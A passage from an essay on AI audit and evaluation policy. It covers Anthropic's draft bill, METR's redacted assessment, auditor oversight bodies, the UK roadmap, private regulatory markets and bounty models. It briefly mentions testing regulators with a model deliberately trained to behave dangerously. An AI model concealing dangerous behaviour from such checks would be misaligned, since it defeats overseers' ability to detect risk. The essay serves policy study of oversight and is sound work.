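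Anthropic presents most of these safeguards as options. In October, Politico reported that the company had been circulating a confidential draft bill in Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent catastrophic risk to the department within 72 hours of completing an assessment. Developers could pay evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

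Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators could certify themselves and the department could never set standards for them. The rival FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would license evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI predicted that auditors under Anthropic's draft would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point."

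The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including the Illinois Act. In June Anthropic said Congress should do this only if the federal rules met or exceeded the strongest measures in its framework. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the framework's proposals. After the criticism, the company's head of federal affairs promised to revise the wording on state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

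Anthropic has voluntarily tried part of the framework. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

Three weeks later, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR reported that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk freely, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

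Anthropic's reason for the cuts is plausible, and METR's openness about them makes it less likely that they hide a disagreement. But readers cannot follow most of the argument themselves, so they have to trust METR as a shopper trusts an organic certifier. Because readers would still depend on an evaluator that had better access, it matters more who pays the evaluator and who checks its work.

### Levels of assurance and an overseer for auditors

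The public may not know whether a company's outside auditor spent a day with some documents or months inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make this difference clear. At the first level, which is the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system. At the second, they see more confidential information, take less on trust and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company.

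Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level, and they call for research and pilot projects to make such audits possible.

SOC 2 reports come in two types, one more thorough than the other, but many buyers only asked whether a supplier had a report. Buyers could ignore AI assurance levels in the same way unless governments or insurers insist on a particular level. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments start by requiring audits of the frontier AI they buy. They also want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true, for example after a major change to the model. Randy Constant's organic certificate, by contrast, stayed valid all year no matter how much grain he sold.

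Proposed independence rules include disclosure of financial relationships and standard contract terms, so that a developer cannot shop for an auditor that accepts worse terms. People would have to wait before moving from a developer to an auditor or the reverse. The final version of California's AB 1405 dropped a similar 12-month bar on auditors joining their clients.

Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on their clients, but their more developed proposal is an "auditor of auditors". This non-profit body would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created to oversee the auditors of listed companies after Enron's collapse.

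Listed companies still choose and pay their auditors, so the PCAOB is a precedent for supervising auditors but not for changing who pays them. The NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, described the system of financial audit standards as relatively effective and listed audit oversight boards among the ideas that AI policy might borrow from it. If that judgment is right, the client-pays model can work reasonably well under a strong supervisor. AI assurance has nothing to match the PCAOB's resources, though, and Brundage uses the size of the PCAOB's staff to illustrate the gap in Fathom's *Congressional Briefing*, an account of a panel for lawmakers.

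A cheaper first step would be for companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund independent studies of how good existing audits are and publish the results. Brundage and colleagues recommend this too. The studies could begin without a new law, and they would work as back-checks if researchers repeated some of the original tests.

### Professional bodies for individual auditors

Some groups want AI auditing to become a profession like medicine or law, with training, codes of conduct and membership that a professional body can take away. Doctors and lawyers can lose the right to practise for misconduct, and a similar threat could discourage individual auditors from writing lenient reports.

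In the reputation model, a professional code enforced by expulsion raises what an individual stands to lose. If an employee signs a false report and it comes to light, the firm may lose one client, but expulsion from the profession could end the employee's career. A code also gives employees a reason to refuse when a manager asks them to soften a finding.

Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers*, a set of recommendations from a coalition of companies and non-profit groups, describes how professional bodies for AI assurers could work. They would vet applicants, keep public registers of members, investigate complaints and publish disciplinary outcomes. Once insurers offered suitable policies, members would have to carry insurance against claims over bad work, which would give insurers a reason to examine how members worked.

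The most useful recommendation may be a clause in membership agreements that lets the body see confidential client information. An investigator could then compare several of an auditor's reports, as DeepDelver's group did with Delve's. Clients would have to accept that one more organisation could see their secrets, and frontier developers might well refuse.

Interviews in *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) suggest that the field is some way from having such a body. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, interviewed 15 people who worked on AI audits, evaluations, standards or training. The interviewees agreed that auditors need technical and legal knowledge and experience of risk management. They disagreed on how much of each an auditor needs and on who should certify auditors, and some feared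 that certification would not make practice more consistent. Groves and colleagues conclude that certification is "not a silver bullet" and recommend separate tracks for different specialisms.

Their glossary defines a third-party auditor as one with no contractual relationship with the company it audits. An auditor with such a contract is a second party. By that definition, auditors hired by developers under the Illinois Act will be second-party auditors, although the Act calls them third parties.

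Professional discipline has limits. In accountancy, the firms behind "fast and easy" SOC 2 reports already had licences, a professional code and peer review. Training may help more. It seemed to help in the factory audits that Short and colleagues studied, although payment still influenced those audits.

In *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an article by Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN says there will always be a "perception of loss of impartiality when it's a pay-for-play business." He proposes accreditors who hold everyone to the rules. Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, would also build accreditation first, because clients can't tell which firms can do the work. Rumman Chowdhury, founder of Humane Intelligence, says she always works with the client to define a good result, because clear standards don't exist. An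 auditor in that position depends on the client for the definition of a good result as well as the fee, and no professional code can fix this until somebody else writes the standard.

### Why Britain postponed accreditation

The British government had to choose between these remedies, and it put people before firms. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compares three ways to raise the quality of AI auditing and related services, a British market with 524 companies:

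- **Professionalisation** would certify or register individuals with the right skills.
- **Process certification** would give a quality mark to a method, such as a test for bias.
- **Accreditation** would assess whole firms, through the national accreditor UKAS.

The government chose to start with professionalisation. It thought that firms offered too wide a range of services for one set of accreditation requirements, and that certifying methods could suggest a consensus that did not yet exist. Certification can also be slow and expensive. The roadmap cites a cybersecurity product scheme in which approval took six months to a year on average. An AI audit method might be out of date by then.

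A consortium is to spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills auditors need and a survey of the information they need from clients. A certification or registration scheme might follow, perhaps starting with auditors. The precedent is the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets professional standards for cyber security workers. The government also promised £11 million for new methods of testing AI.

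Accrediting firms against vague standards would have been a mistake, because a buyer might take the accreditation as proof of a good audit. But while accreditation is delayed, firms can decline to sign a voluntary code and win clients with cheap, lenient work. The roadmap lists four obstacles to a trustworthy market: quality, skills, access to information and innovation. It does not list auditors' dependence on their clients' fees, so that problem would remain even if the profession succeeded.

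UKAS is still developing accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers. That accreditation will show whether a certifier can check a company's procedures, but not whether an audit firm can test a model.

### Private regulators that compete for clients

A more ambitious proposal would turn auditors into regulators. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) argue that governments are too slow and lack the money and expertise to regulate AI alone, and that companies cannot be trusted to regulate themselves. They propose a market of private regulators, which could be businesses or non-profits.

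Under one proposal, the government would decide what regulation must achieve, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license regulators that could show their methods would achieve it. Every AI company would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one, and switch. The regulators could impose requirements, demand data and issue fines. They would compete on price and convenience but not on safety, because any regulator that missed the government's targets could lose its licence.

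Competition would reward regulators for finding cheaper and better methods, and safety researchers could leave AI companies to start regulatory businesses. Clark and Hadfield, both affiliated with OpenAI at the time, imagined its safety team becoming such a business. Companies would pay most of the cost through fees, though the government would still need staff to check the regulators.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* promotes a looser version of Clark and Hadfield's proposal. Licensed organisations would compete to verify AI systems against government standards, but companies could choose whether to take part. Those that did would receive a trusted mark and "legal clarity". California's SB 813 has a similar structure without the government standards. Under Clark and Hadfield's proposal, a company that disliked every regulator would still have to choose one.

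#### The race to leniency

Companies could shop among private regulators as they do among certifiers. Clark and Hadfield acknowledge that without strong oversight, regulators may "only 'compete' by lowering their standards", and cite the credit rating agencies as a warning.

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors originally paid for the ratings, but in the 1970s the agencies began charging the borrowers instead. American regulators had meanwhile written ratings into their rules, so borrowers needed a good rating to sell bonds to banks and pension funds. The regulators did little to supervise the agencies and protected them from lawsuits over inaccurate ratings. The agencies gave top grades to mortgage-backed securities that turned out to be junk in the financial crisis of 2008. After errors damaged Standard & Poor's reputation, the agency recovered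 by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors.

Clark and Hadfield reply that the agencies failed for want of supervision, and that supervision is easier when a government has to watch five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies. Competitors would also have a reason to report one another for cheating. They give two more hopeful examples:

- Five countries, including the United States and Japan, accept a single audit of a medical device maker from an approved private auditor. Government staff watch some of the audits. The number of manufacturers taking part rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018.
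- In England and Wales, a government-appointed board approves the bodies that regulate lawyers and can intervene if they fail. Nine bodies had approval when Clark and Hadfield wrote.

Neither case is conclusive. Growth in the number of manufacturers in the scheme shows that it is convenient, but not that its audits are good, and Clark and Hadfield said it was too early to judge them. Most lawyers answer to the regulator for their own branch of the profession, so there is less regulator shopping to prevent.

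Their reply works only if the government can measure results. It can count car accidents, but catastrophes are too rare to compare regulators by. Suppose each of two regulators oversees four developers. Each developer has a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year under the strict regulator and a 2 per cent chance under the lenient one. After five years, the strict regulator has about an 82 per cent chance of a clean record, and the lenient one has about a 67 per cent chance. The government would probably see two clean records and so see no reason to act.

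Governments would need a way to test regulators without waiting for a disaster. Clark and Hadfield suggest that governments could attack a drone's software themselves to see whether the regulator's procedures hold up. For frontier models, an official could give a regulator a model deliberately trained to behave dangerously and see whether the regulator found the behaviour, much as Missouri tested George Reuter with an invented college. Such tests would cost money and require expertise.

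Clark and Hadfield warn that if only two or three companies build a type of AI, there won't be enough work to keep several regulators competing. Only slightly more companies than that build frontier AI.

#### Paying regulators for what they prevent

Governments might try to make regulators less lenient by paying them for each unsafe company they catch. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to show why such bounties can fail.

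In the model, a regulator decides whether to invest in good tests, which cost it 1, or to do almost nothing for free. AI companies see what it has chosen before they decide whether to take safety seriously. In the case that matters most, companies behave safely under a thorough regulator and cut corners under a careless one. The table shows what the regulator earns in that case if the government offers 1.2:

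| Government payment | Thorough regulator | Careless regulator |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0 |
| 1.2 for catching an unsafe company | −1 | 0 |
| 1.2 always, unless it misses an unsafe company | 0.2 | 0 |

A thorough regulator never collects a bounty, because companies behave when it is present. A careless one never collects either, because it detects nothing, but it also spends nothing on tests. A larger bounty would not help. Bova and colleagues recommend always paying regulators and taking the money back if they miss something they should have caught. Only the thorough regulator then keeps its payment, so investing in good tests is profitable as long as the payment exceeds their cost.

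Under the proposal to reward carbon auditors for each overclaimed credit they find, a good auditor would deter overclaiming and so earn less. The Gujarat bonuses avoided this problem by rewarding auditors for readings that matched the back-check, whether or not the factory was over the limit.

The recommended payment can fail to reward thorough regulators when companies cut corners whatever the regulator does. With Bova and colleagues' figures, a thorough regulator then misses them so often that it keeps the payment only 36 per cent of the time and ends up worse off than a careless one. Very generous payments would fix that but could also slow down companies whose products pose little risk. The government would also need capable inspectors of its own to find out what the regulator missed. Bova and colleagues tested the idea on simulated markets of 50 regulators and 50 companies, and no government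 has tried it on AI. A clearinghouse could run a version without public money by holding back part of each auditor's fee until later tests had found no problem that the auditor should have reported.

### Who gains from each design

Developers keep the most control when they decide when to invite outside assessors and how much to show them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for frontier developers, describes this arrangement, saying developers "may engage" assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. Developers know their models best, but they could also use that knowledge to avoid tests the models would fail.

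Auditors gain from laws that require audits and from accreditation that keeps out cheaper rivals. They would also like legal protection, which Chowdhury calls one of the most useful things legislation could provide. Brundage's co-authors include people from METR, Apollo Research, the insurer behind AIUC-1 and the testing company UL Solutions, all of which could win work if governments adopted the paper's proposals. Their experience also makes the paper well informed about what auditors need to see.

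Professional bodies gain members if governments register individuals. BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, had called for registration of AI auditors and says its recommendations appear throughout the British roadmap.

Advocacy groups do not sell audits, so they are freer to criticise the market. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. But these groups do not have to run the systems they design or recruit the auditors.

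In June, Anthropic proposed assigning evaluators to developers at random, which was more than its commercial interest required because developers would lose their choice of evaluator. The draft bill it took to Congress that autumn let evaluators certify themselves.
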